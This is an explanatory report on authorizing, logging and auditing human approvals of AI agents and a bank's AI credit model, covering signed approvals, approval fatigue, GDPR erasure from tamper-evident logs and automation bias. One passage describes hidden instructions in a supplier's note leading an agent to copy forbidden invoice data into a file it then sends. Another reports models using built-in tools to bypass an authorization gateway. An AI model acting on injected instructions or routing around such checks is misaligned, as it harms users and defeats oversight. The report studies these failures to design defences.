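*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can obtain a grant without handling the person's password. The agent asks the authorization server for permission, and the server contacts the person directly, for example through an app on their phone. If the person approves, the server issues an access token, a digital pass that the agent presents to the mail gateway or another service. That service checks the token before it acts.

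In September 2026, an IETF working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, now called AIMS (AI Identity Management System). Zhao and colleagues quote the September text, in which confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to tie each confirmation to a grant from the server. Under this rule, Alvarez's click on tx-23 did not count as authorization.

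AIMS is still a draft and creates no legal duty. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the protocol they recommend for contacting the person fits poorly when a question arises mid-task. Zhao and colleagues found that the draft's minimum audit record includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A bank could meet that minimum with a log that shows the officer approved "send offer" but omits the applicant and the amount. A separate proposal, IETF's *OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026), would have the server add cryptographic proof of the person's confirmation to the grant.

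Requiring a grant only helps if the agent can't act without one. Kodathala's gateway accepts an agent's requests only if they follow a recent message signed with the user's secret key. In his tests, the gateway stopped every attack on all 15 models. But when he left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used those and bypassed the gateway. The signed message also authorizes anything the gateway's policy allows that user to do, so it shows whom the agent was working for, but not that the user approved a particular action.

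### A bound approval for the loan

To prove approval of a particular action, the signature has to cover that action. Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a format that suits the loan. Before an officer can use it, an enrolment service confirms that his private key sits in secure hardware on his device. An approval then takes five steps:

1. The lending software sends the proposed action to the officer's device.
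2. The device displays the action as text, and the officer approves it, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The secure hardware signs the approval.
4. The system that is about to send the offer recalculates the hashes from that offer. It also checks the signature, the time limit and whether anyone has used this approval before.
5. If everything is in order, the system marks the approval as used and sends the offer.

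In simplified form, the device calculates

signature = Sign(private key, H(action) ‖ H(screen text) ‖ single-use number ‖ expiry)

For entry 5, the approval could look like this:

| Part | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Offer a loan in case 3071, against the AI's advice | Using the approval for another applicant |
| Terms | €12,000 over 48 months | Changing the amount |
| Document | Hash of the offer letter | Swapping the letter |
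| Screen text | Hash of the text on the officer's device | Signing a different text from the one displayed |
| Single-use number | A long random number | Sending a second offer on the same approval |
| Time limit | Signed at 14:02, expires at 14:07 | Using an old approval after the facts have changed |
| Signature | Made with the officer's key | Approving without his device |

If someone changes €12,000 to €21,000, the hash of the action no longer matches and the system refuses to send the offer. Thallapelly recommends a two-minute limit, but this bank would need a longer one because it sent the offer three minutes after the approval. The system marks the single-use number as used only after every other check succeeds. Otherwise an attacker could copy the approval in transit, submit a damaged version first and make the system reject the real one as a repeat.

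Passkeys, which many organisations already use, provide part of this. Kasselman and colleagues recommend them for signing in to the authorization server. A passkey is a private key that a person unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN, and it works only with the website that registered it, so a fake sign-in page cannot use it. However, signing in with a passkey does not show what the person approved afterwards. The bank could include the hash of the loan offer in the data that the passkey signs, but the usual passkey prompt would not display the terms of the loan.

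The display matters because the officer cannot read a hash. If malware controls his phone, it can show him €1,200 while the key signs an approval for €12,000. In the draft, the device reports whether its software seems intact, but Thallapelly notes that this is only the device's own claim. A separate card reader with a small screen would be harder to infect, though it could show only a few lines. Even if the display is accurate, the draft forbids treating a valid approval as proof that the person understood or legally consented.

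### When the reviewer sees the action but misses its effect

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look right. If the user signs an approval that specifies the exact recipient and the file's hash, the approval will be valid even though the file contains data the user had forbidden the agent to send.

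The researchers tested how often people catch harmful requests. In the test, 80 volunteers each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests in one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
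| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with a summary of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

A bound approval guarantees only that the exact details were on the screen. Reviewers who saw those details still approved 43% of the harmful requests. More context helped but took more time, and the summary may have helped further, although the study was too small to be sure. The volunteers were not loan officers judging their own cases, so the percentages may not apply to a bank, but there is no reason to assume that a signature makes a reviewer attentive.

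Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of either. The officer's remark that the applicant had been "back on full pay since June" is better evidence that he understood the case, because he had to find that fact in the file.

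### Approving each action or a batch

People who are asked to approve every action pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so developers with more to lose might do better.

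Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, an option some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

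Zhao and colleagues prefer that a person approve a defined batch. In their email case, one grant can list several documents for one recipient, and an auditor can still check each email against the list. The bank could do the same with 40 letters confirming loans its officers have already approved. It would put the letters' hashes in a Merkle tree and have the officer sign the top hash, so a 41st letter would not match the signed hash.

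Approval can also cover a whole plan. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the programming agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished changes. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changes more often.

A standing rule is much looser than a batch, because it covers actions that nobody has listed yet. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action separately. Another first set rules for four categories, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

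The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. The rules let little of it through on their own, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 unwanted actions in this group, and a participant had approved 133 of them when asked. Yan's results give reason not to assume that rules set in advance are safer, but the study did not include a fixed list like the bank's 40 letters.

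The bank could therefore use batches for routine letters and require individual approval for refusals and overrides, where a mistake affects someone's life. It also has to record when cases were approved as a batch. If the software writes 40 separate entries that all read "approved by the officer at 14:02", an examiner may believe that the officer made 40 decisions. An auditor could test how carefully officers review individual cases by planting obviously wrong recommendations, as Anthropic's researchers did with commands, and counting how many are approved. The bank would have to stop the planted recommendations before they reached an applicant.

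### Whether the officer could refuse

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than from trust in the agent. It also asks what a refusal means if the agent can reach the same result another way.

At the bank, an officer may have to write a page to justify each override but nothing to accept the AI's advice. He may have 60 files to finish by five o'clock, or fear personal liability if an override goes wrong. His signature looks the same in all these cases. An auditor can learn more by comparing how long it takes to accept and to override a recommendation, and by checking how often managers reversed an officer's decision. She should also check whether any loan that an officer refused was still issued through another channel.

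### Strong proof of identity and the officer's privacy

A device signature protects the officer from forged approvals, but it also makes a leaked log more damaging to him. If a stolen database identifies him only by a staff number, he can dispute the entry, because an administrator could have typed it. But a thief who has a signed approval and a record of whose key signed it can prove to anyone that the officer made the decision.

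The device can check his fingerprint locally and use it only to unlock the key, so the bank does not need the fingerprint. But the bank receives the exact time of each approval and a report on the state of his device. If that device is his private phone, the bank gets information about an employee's property, so it should provide a separate device. Kasselman and colleagues also advise organisations to put as little personal information as possible in tokens and to log only a token's identifier or hash.

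An officer can sign under a code and still be accountable. In Thallapelly's design, the enrolment service records whose key it registered, while the system that checks approvals looks up the key by its hash. The bank's personnel department, which holds the table linking the code R-17 to the officer, could run the enrolment service and register his key under that code. The lending system could then confirm that an authorised officer had signed without identifying him.

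This works well against outsiders, but colleagues can still compare R-17's approvals with the staff rota. Group signatures, which cryptographers have studied since 1991, would prevent that. Any of the branch's 12 officers could sign for the group, and only a designated party could find out which one had signed. But like a new code every day, group signatures would stop an auditor from seeing how one officer decides across many cases. The secure hardware in ordinary phones also may not support them. Thallapelly allows only one type of signature, partly because that hardware supports it.

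Giving each officer one code and one key is therefore the more practical choice for the bank. The personnel department could still protect a favoured officer by claiming that R-17 was somebody else. The bank can prevent this by publishing, when each officer enrols, a salted commitment to the link between his code, key and name.

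## Whether data can be erased from a log that must stay intact

The officer's signed approval is good evidence only while it stays unchanged, but the people it describes may have a legal right to have parts of it changed or deleted. Suppose the applicant learns that entry 5 mentions her father's stroke and, seven months after the bank approved her loan, asks the bank to erase everything in the log about her and her family.

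If the bank deletes the whole entry, nobody can explain the override, and a hash chain calculated from the full text no longer verifies. But keeping the whole entry may break data protection law. Engineers usually suggest deleting the text and leaving its hash in the chain. Whether this counts as erasure depends largely on whether the leftover hash is personal data. The most detailed official answer is in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR.

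### What the applicant can demand

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on any of six grounds, two of which matter here. The bank may no longer need the data for the purpose it collected them for, or it may have processed them unlawfully. Article 16 gives her a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of her own.

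The bank must also keep records. The GDPR itself requires it to be able to show that it complies, and the AI Act will require it to keep logs. Anti-money-laundering law requires it to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after the customer relationship ends.

Article 17(3) settles most of these conflicts. The right to erasure does not apply to the extent that the bank needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. This exemption covers only the data needed for those purposes, so a duty to keep one field of entry 5 does not justify keeping the other seven.

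The AI Act's six-month minimum would not help the bank much. It probably never covered the reason the officer typed, and it has run out by the seventh month. The bank would have to argue that a four-year loan requires a longer period, and a regulator could disagree. The anti-money-laundering rule sets a longer period, but it mainly covers the loan file and gives the bank little reason to keep the AI's recommendation.

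The exception for legal claims covers more of entry 5. If the borrower stops paying and accuses the bank of careless lending, both sides will need to know why the officer overrode the AI. But almost any record could conceivably matter in a lawsuit, so the bank should tie each field's deletion date to a particular type of claim to keep the exception from making the right to erasure meaningless.

Organisations often get these exceptions wrong. Sun and colleagues analysed 205 decisions about erasure from the GDPR's first five years, and in 78 of them the organisation had misread an exception, overlooked another law, or both. Organisations must also explain a valid exception. Danish law required the betting company Bet365 to keep betting data for five years, but the regulator sanctioned the company for not telling the customer this.

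The researchers found no case in which a regulator punished an organisation for erasing too much data, and suggest erasing unless an exception clearly applies. That advice suits a marketing database better than a judgment log, because the applicant may need the log as evidence.

### What the guidelines accept

The EDPB adopted its final blockchain guidelines on 7 July 2026. They do not bind the courts, but they come from the authorities that would handle the applicant's complaint. Under the guidelines, a blockchain's inability to delete data is not an excuse: "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance with GDPR requirements". Regulators had already taken this position on ordinary databases. According to Sun and colleagues, the retailer Carrefour and a Danish taxi company argued that their database structure prevented them from deleting email addresses or phone numbers,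 and the regulators ordered them to redesign the databases.

An organisation that wants to keep personal data for as long as the chain exists must justify that period. If it needs the data for less time, it must be able to delete or anonymise them when that shorter period ends. If nobody planned for this, the organisation may have to delete the whole chain.

The EDPB strongly discourages putting personal data on a chain as plain text. It then considers three ways to disguise them.

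Encryption is the weakest of these in the long run. Once the bank destroys the key, nobody can read the text unless they break the encryption or have a leaked copy of the key. Encrypted personal data remain personal data, and the EDPB expects even the best encryption to fail eventually if the chain lasts indefinitely. A thief who copied the officer's encrypted reason this year could keep it and read it once the encryption fails.

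The EDPB considers hashes without a salt or key generally inadequate for personal data on a public blockchain, because an attacker can test guesses against them. A salted or keyed hash resists guessing, but it is still personal data because the bank holds the text and the salt and can use them to link the hash to the applicant. Once the bank deletes the salt, nobody should be able to make that link, provided that the hash function remains secure and the salt has not leaked. The EDPB does not say that the hash is then anonymous.

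It also treats salted and keyed hashes alike, although they differ when one person asks for erasure. If the bank uses one key for the whole log, destroying it to erase entry 5 would leave the bank unable to check any of the other entries. A separate salt for each field avoids this.

The EDPB is most confident about perfectly hiding commitments, such as Pedersen's. Once the bank has deleted the data and the random value used to make the commitment (the "witness"), nobody can recover or even recognise the data from the commitment left in the chain. For every reason the officer could have written, exactly one random value would have produced the same commitment, so the commitment alone doesn't reveal which reason the officer wrote.

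A powerful enough computer could still break the binding of such a commitment. But the binding only has to last while entry 5 may serve as evidence, perhaps ten years, whereas the hiding has to last for as long as the family cares about its privacy.

The EDPB's guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. They list keyed hashes among the better forms for data that must go on a chain, but later advise against recording hashed personal data there at all. The later advice may refer only to plain hashes, but the EDPB does not say so.

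### A log run by one organisation

The blockchains the EDPB has in mind are databases that many participants copy and agree on without a central manager. The bank's log is not one of these, and parts of the guidelines do not cover even a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself. The EDPB still expects such an organisation to consider whether it needs the technology, and suggests the same protective measures could be useful.

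The GDPR applies to the bank's log in any case, and the bank has less excuse for not erasing data than the users of a public blockchain do. It knows where its copies are, can order its suppliers to delete theirs, and does not need the agreement of thousands of strangers. The warning about plain hashes concerns public blockchains. A plain hash behind good access controls is less exposed, but after an erasure an employee could still use it to confirm a guess about the father.

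The guidelines apply more directly if the bank anchors its log on a public blockchain. An evening checkpoint containing only the top hash of the day's salted entries reveals almost nothing about any applicant. But if the bank anchored each override immediately, as Brömme's design would allow, the public record would show that something happened at 14:02, and somebody who knew that the applicant received her offer three minutes later could connect the two.

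The bank could also build a chain that permits edits. *Blockchain Mutability* (Politou, Casino and colleagues, 2019) reviews proposals for blockchains that can be changed to satisfy the right to erasure. One technique is the chameleon hash, which lets whoever holds a secret key replace an entry's text without changing its hash, so the rest of the chain still verifies. The key would let the bank remove the mention of the stroke, but it would also let the bank change "override" to "accept" without a trace. An outside party would therefore have to hold the key, or a share of it, and record each use. For a judgment log, deleting the text behind a commitment is safer because the bank could remove evidence that way but could not forge it.

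### Data that are personal only for some people

The auditor who holds the bank's checkpoints may be in a different legal position from the bank. The Court of Justice considered a similar situation in a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the SRB asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave some of the comments to the audit firm Deloitte, with codes in place of the commenters' names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

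According to the Court of Justice's press release on its judgment, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), coded data are not always personal data for everyone. Coding can prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned even though the sender still can. The auditor could therefore hold commitments that are anonymous for her but personal data for the bank, which has the salts.

The court also held that a personal opinion is closely linked to whoever expresses it. The officer's reason for the override is therefore personal data about him as well as about the applicant, so he too could ask the bank to erase it. The bank could normally refuse for as long as it needs the reason to account for the decision.

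In deciding the complaint, the court judged the duty to inform people from the sender's point of view when the sender collected the data. By that reasoning, the bank must tell applicants that an auditor will receive coded entries, even if the auditor cannot identify anyone from them.

The judgment does not resolve the erasure question. The case concerned a duty to inform people under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, and it did not involve destroying a key or a salt. The court sent the case back to the lower court.

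On the same day as the blockchain guidelines, the Board adopted a draft that applies the ruling more widely, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are anonymous for an organisation if the likelihood that it could identify someone is insignificant. The likelihood does not have to be zero. The result depends on who holds the data:

| Who holds the commitments | Likely position under the draft |
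|---|---|
| The bank, with the text and salts | Personal data |
| A company that runs the log on the bank's behalf | Personal data, because the bank's position decides |
| An independent auditor without the salts | Possibly anonymous |
| The same auditor, if she is likely to pass them to someone who can identify the applicant | Personal data |

The last row could apply to ordinary audits. When an auditor sends a commitment back to the bank and asks it to open the field, she gives the commitment to someone who can identify the applicant. She also could not rely on a contract that forbids her to identify people, because the draft does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one. The EDPB also warns against arguing that a recipient has no motive to identify people. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* (2026) finds the draft less helpful for companies that process data for others,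 and concludes that the draft raises the standard of evidence for anyone who relies on a legal ban or a recipient's lack of interest.

The draft's criteria are whether the data contain a unique record about one person, whether someone could link them to other data about that person, and whether they allow specific inferences about her. Suppose the bank erased the officer's reason but kept the rest of entry 5. If entry 5 was the only override that afternoon, the record is unique and the bank can link it to the loan file. The remaining fields are therefore still personal data for the bank, which needs an exception to keep them. Destroying the salt for the reason can at most anonymize the commitment to it.

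Anonymous data can become personal again if better technology makes identification likely, so the EDPB recommends reassessing anonymity regularly. This is another reason for the bank to use perfectly hiding commitments.

The consultation on the draft anonymisation guidelines ended on 30 October 2026, according to Berlin's data protection authority, which led the drafting (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026). The blockchain guidelines took 15 months from draft to final version. At the same pace, the final anonymisation guidelines would appear in October 2027, two months before the AI Act's rules for credit systems apply. The law may also change. In July, EU negotiators were still discussing a legislative package that touches on the definition of personal data (SKW Schwarz, *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data*, 2026).

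### The request after seven months

The bank can now answer the applicant field by field. No regulator has ruled on a case like this, but the following answer fits the law and the guidelines.

| Part of entry 5 | What the bank does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The father's stroke | Erases it | The override makes sense without it, and health data need a special justification |
| Copies of her documents | Erases them from the log | The loan file holds the originals |
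| "Back on full pay since June" | Keeps it until the time for claims has passed | It explains the override |
| Recommendation, score, model version, decision | Keeps them for the same period | Either side may need them in a dispute |
| Reviewer | Keeps the code R-17 | Somebody has to answer for the decision |

The father could also have asked the bank to remove his illness from the log.

How completely the stroke disappears depends on how the bank built the log months earlier.

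| What the chain contains | How the bank erases the stroke | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | Rewrites the entry and every later hash | A chain that no longer matches the auditor's checkpoints |
| Encrypted text | Destroys the key | Encrypted text that someone may read one day |
| A plain hash | Deletes the text | A hash that can confirm a correct guess |
| A salted hash | Deletes the text and the salt | A hash that nobody can match while the hash function holds |
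| A perfectly hiding commitment | Deletes the text and the random value | A number that fits any text |

The last three designs store the text outside the chain, where the bank can delete it. The bank should also encrypt the text, but it needs to rely on destroying the key only for copies it cannot reach immediately, such as old backups. If those backups expire after 90 days, it hardly matters that the encryption could be broken decades later, unless a thief has already taken a copy.

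A practical difficulty remains if the officer wrote about the stroke and the return to full pay in the same field. A single commitment covers both sentences, so erasing one destroys the proof of the other. The bank could rescue the business reason in five steps:

1. It blocks access to the field, so that nobody reads or deletes it in the meantime.
2. An outside auditor checks the original text against the commitment in the chain and confirms that a shorter version preserves the business reason.
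3. The bank adds a new entry with the shorter version and the auditor's signature.
4. It deletes the original text, the random value and the encryption key, and lets the backups expire.
5. It tells the applicant what it has erased, what it has kept and why.

The new entry must not explain the change with a note such as "father's illness removed", which would put the illness back into the log. The procedure also requires one more person to read about the stroke. Separate fields for business and family details would have avoided both problems.

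The bank has a month to respond to the applicant, though the deletion itself may take longer, according to Sun and colleagues. It also has to notify anyone who received the text, such as a supplier that monitors its software, of the erasure. In 17 of the cases in their study, organisations told people they had erased the data when they had done nothing. The applicant cannot inspect the bank's backups, so the auditor's signature gives her some assurance, but only about the steps the auditor saw.

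### Correcting an entry that is evidence of a mistake

Correcting a mistake is harder than erasing data if the mistake affected the decision. Suppose a clerk typed the applicant's monthly pay as €1,900 when it was €2,900, and credit model 3.2 calculated the 31% risk from the wrong figure. The applicant asks the bank to correct the log.

If the bank replaced €1,900 with €2,900, the entry would misleadingly show the model advising against a loan to somebody with a good income, and an engineer might blame the model for the clerk's mistake. The applicant did not earn €1,900, but the original entry correctly records that the model received that figure.

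The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam paper. Whether data are accurate depends on what the record is for, and an exam paper records what the candidate knew on the day. He therefore cannot have wrong answers corrected afterwards as inaccurate data.

The EDPB accepts that an organisation can sometimes satisfy the right to correction on a blockchain by adding a transaction that cancels an earlier one, even though the earlier one remains visible. In other cases the organisation has to erase the error. The EDPB's guidelines give no test for telling these cases apart. For a judgment log, a sensible test is whether the error helps to explain the decision.

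| Mistake | What the bank adds | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| The model received the wrong income | The right income and a new score | It stays, marked as wrong |
| The officer described another applicant's father | The right reason, and a note that he had confused two files | The bank erases it |
| The applicant thinks a 31% risk is unfair | Her statement | It stays, because the model did calculate 31% |

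The bank must also correct the loan file and any system that still uses the wrong income, so that the next model doesn't repeat the mistake.

The inclusion proof for entry 5 still works after the bank adds a correction at the end of the log, so the bank could mislead a court by showing it the old income with valid hashes and leaving out the correction. To prevent this, the bank can keep a second Merkle tree that lists all corrected entries in numerical order, and include its top hash in every checkpoint.

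Suppose the list contains entries 3, 5 and 9. If a court asks about entry 6, the bank proves that 5 and 9 are next to each other in the list, so entry 6 has no correction. The bank cannot prove that entry 5 has no correction, because 3 and 9 are not next to each other. The auditor has to check that the list is complete and in order, but the court then needs only a short proof.

### What industry and lawyers object to

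Bitkom (2025), an association of more than 2,200 companies in Germany's digital economy, responded to the EDPB's draft blockchain guidelines in June 2025. It asked the EDPB to confirm that an organisation can satisfy the right to erasure by destroying the decryption keys or by deleting the data stored outside the chain. It argued that the meaning of deletion in EU case law depends on the context and can range from restricting access to actual destruction.

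Ordinary deletion gives some support to the argument that destroying an encryption key counts as erasing the data. Most computers only mark a deleted file's space as free, and the content can survive until something overwrites it. The American standards agency NIST accepts destroying encryption keys as one way to erase a storage device. It would be odd if the law accepted an ordinary deletion that leaves readable traces but rejected destroying the only key to a well-encrypted text.

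Others objected to the idea that an organisation might have to delete a whole blockchain. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani told the EDPB that its draft was disconnected from how blockchains operate in practice. Their objection is reasonable for public blockchains, where no single party can delete every copy. The bank can delete its log, but this would destroy the evidence about everyone else in it.

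Some respondents to the consultation asked the EDPB to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB treated these requests as a misreading of the guidelines and referred to a clarifying footnote. The footnote lists information stored on a chain that may be personal data, such as event logs and account addresses, but does not cover destroying keys. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes in the final text. It criticised the EDPB for not explaining when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous after the SRB ruling, or what it means in practice that a correction may require erasure.

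The EDPB does have reason to be cautious. A bank can use a strong commitment and still leave the random value in a backup or the applicant's name in a file path. Matheson's *EDPB publishes CEF report on the right to erasure* summarises a 2025 review of how organisations handle erasure requests. Data protection authorities found that some organisations relied on ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion, and that many had difficulty with retention periods and backups. A general approval of key destruction might encourage more of these failures, but the EDPB could answer the industry's question by approving it under strict conditions.

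### What would settle the question

The final anonymisation guidelines would be a good place for such conditions. The draft explains when data are anonymous but gives no guidance on laws that require organisations to erase the original data. The EDPB could add an example in which one organisation runs a log, deletes a text and every copy of its salt, and has an outsider confirm the deletion. The EDPB would then need to state whether the remaining hash is still personal data for that organisation and whether the organisation has complied with Article 17. A second example, about an error that affected a decision, could show when a correction is enough.

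Only the Court of Justice could make a ruling, binding across the EU, on whether making data permanently unreadable counts as erasure or whether an organisation must also remove what is left. A national court would first have to refer a case in which somebody demanded erasure and the organisation kept a salted hash or an encrypted text without its key. Such a case may take years to arise, because an applicant whose bank has told her that her data are gone has little reason to suspect that a hash remains.

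## Whether being recorded improves human judgment

Even after the bank erases the mention of the stroke, entry 5 shows that the officer overrode the AI and why. He knew the entry would show this when he typed his reason. Knowing that may have made him read the file more carefully, or tempted him to accept the AI's advice and write nothing.

Supporters of logging usually argue that reviewers who have to answer for their decisions check more carefully and so catch more of the AI's mistakes. Sceptics expect reviewers to protect themselves. If a loan officer overrides the AI and the borrower defaults, the log shows that he ignored a warning, but if he follows the AI, he can blame the model. He may also settle awkward cases by telephone, outside the log, or record only reasons that could never embarrass him.

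Both effects can occur in the same office, so the dispute is mainly about which is stronger and whether the bank can influence that. Researchers have mostly studied accountability, blame and monitoring separately, and have rarely studied them where an AI advises on real cases.

### Students and pilots who had to answer for their work

The best-known evidence for greater care comes from a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early version with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

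The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed the wrong advice an average of 3.9 times out of six, although the gauges contradicted it. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking. The aid still helped overall, since students with it handled about 89 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

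Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, then tested whether accountability reduces these errors. They made some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their responses, some for other parts of the task, and some for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds, but those accountable for other parts of the task did not. A bank whose managers mainly use the log to count files per hour should therefore not expect logging to improve its officers' decisions.

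Professionals may respond differently from students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they would have to answer for their work had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. This could mean that feeling accountable makes pilots careful, or that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

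In a newer experiment, reported in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), Wilkins had 40 people play a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The published version, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), reports that people who expected an interview shared more, but that the combined score of person and machine did not change significantly.

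The experiment also cannot separate the effect of being recorded from the effect of having to explain oneself, because the two groups differed in both. This matters for the bank, which records every officer but may question only a few.

Reminding people of their responsibility may do little. *Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who read about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read about their own responsibility did not. A bank might therefore get more thorough checks by showing officers cases that credit model 3.2 got wrong than by telling them on screen that they are responsible.

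Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 research review found that accountability makes people think harder only under particular conditions. Several of these conditions depend on who reads a log and why.

| Accountability helps most when | At the bank |
|---|---|
| People know about it before they decide | Officers know that the software logs every decision |
| They do not know what the audience thinks | They can't predict a court's view, but they may know that their manager dislikes overrides |
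| The audience cares how they decided, more than how it turned out | Managers may open entry 5 only after the borrower stops paying |
| The audience is well informed | An experienced lender would qualify, but a manager with only a table of override rates would not |

The bank meets the first condition automatically. To meet the others, it would have to choose some decisions at random, before anyone knows how the loans turned out, and ask the officers to explain them to an experienced lender from outside their branch.

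### How a jury sees a radiologist who disagrees with the AI

A log can also show a court that a reviewer went against the AI's advice. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how this affects blame in a 2025 randomised study in NEJM AI. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Depending on the version, the radiologist had no AI, an AI that also missed the abnormality, or an AI that found it.

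AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the shares who held the radiologist liable:

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which a radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but many more people blamed him when the AI had been right. Bernstein says in the article that missing something the AI found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

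Participants were more lenient when they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. In the brain bleed case, the share who held the radiologist liable fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The bank could therefore record the model's known error rate next to its recommendation to protect officers who override the AI for good reasons.

The participants read a short description instead of sitting through a trial with expert witnesses, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The study covered only abnormalities the radiologist had missed. It did not test whether radiologists change their decisions to avoid blame, though it does show that they would have a reason to.

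The following example shows how strong that reason could be. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a loan and the officer cares only about avoiding blame. His managers blame him for 73% of the cases in which he wrongly overrides the AI and 50% of those in which he wrongly follows it. If q is the probability that the AI is wrong, he should override it only when

0.73 × (1 − q) < 0.50 × q

He would therefore follow the AI unless he thought it was at least 59% likely to be wrong. In practice, the threshold could be much higher, because a refused applicant can never show that she would have repaid. If his managers discovered and blamed only one wrong refusal in ten, he would follow the AI unless he was at least 88% sure that it was wrong.

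Fear of blame would add to a strong existing tendency to follow AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

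Bernstein's group has since tested whether reviewing a scan twice reduces the blame. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53% when he reviewed it twice. It is unknown whether a second review would help when the AI also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

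A log that shows both reviews would help protect an officer who did check the file twice. But a bank could also start requiring a second click on every file because it looks good in court, which would make the record more persuasive without improving any decision.

### What monitoring does to employees

Employers have recorded their staff electronically for decades, so there is more evidence from workplaces. A 2022 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitoring increased stress, whatever form it took.

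Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, also found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). The correlation with stress was 0.11, which means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between employees. Siegel notes in a dissertation on the subject that earlier psychological research had mostly suggested that monitoring harms well-being but improves performance.

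These results count against the simple idea that recording people makes them work better. They are weaker evidence about whether it makes officers judge loans better, because much of the research concerns work such as data entry or telephone calls, where employers can count output. Nobody may know for years whether entry 5 was a good decision. An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects if some officers read files more closely and others make more defensive decisions.

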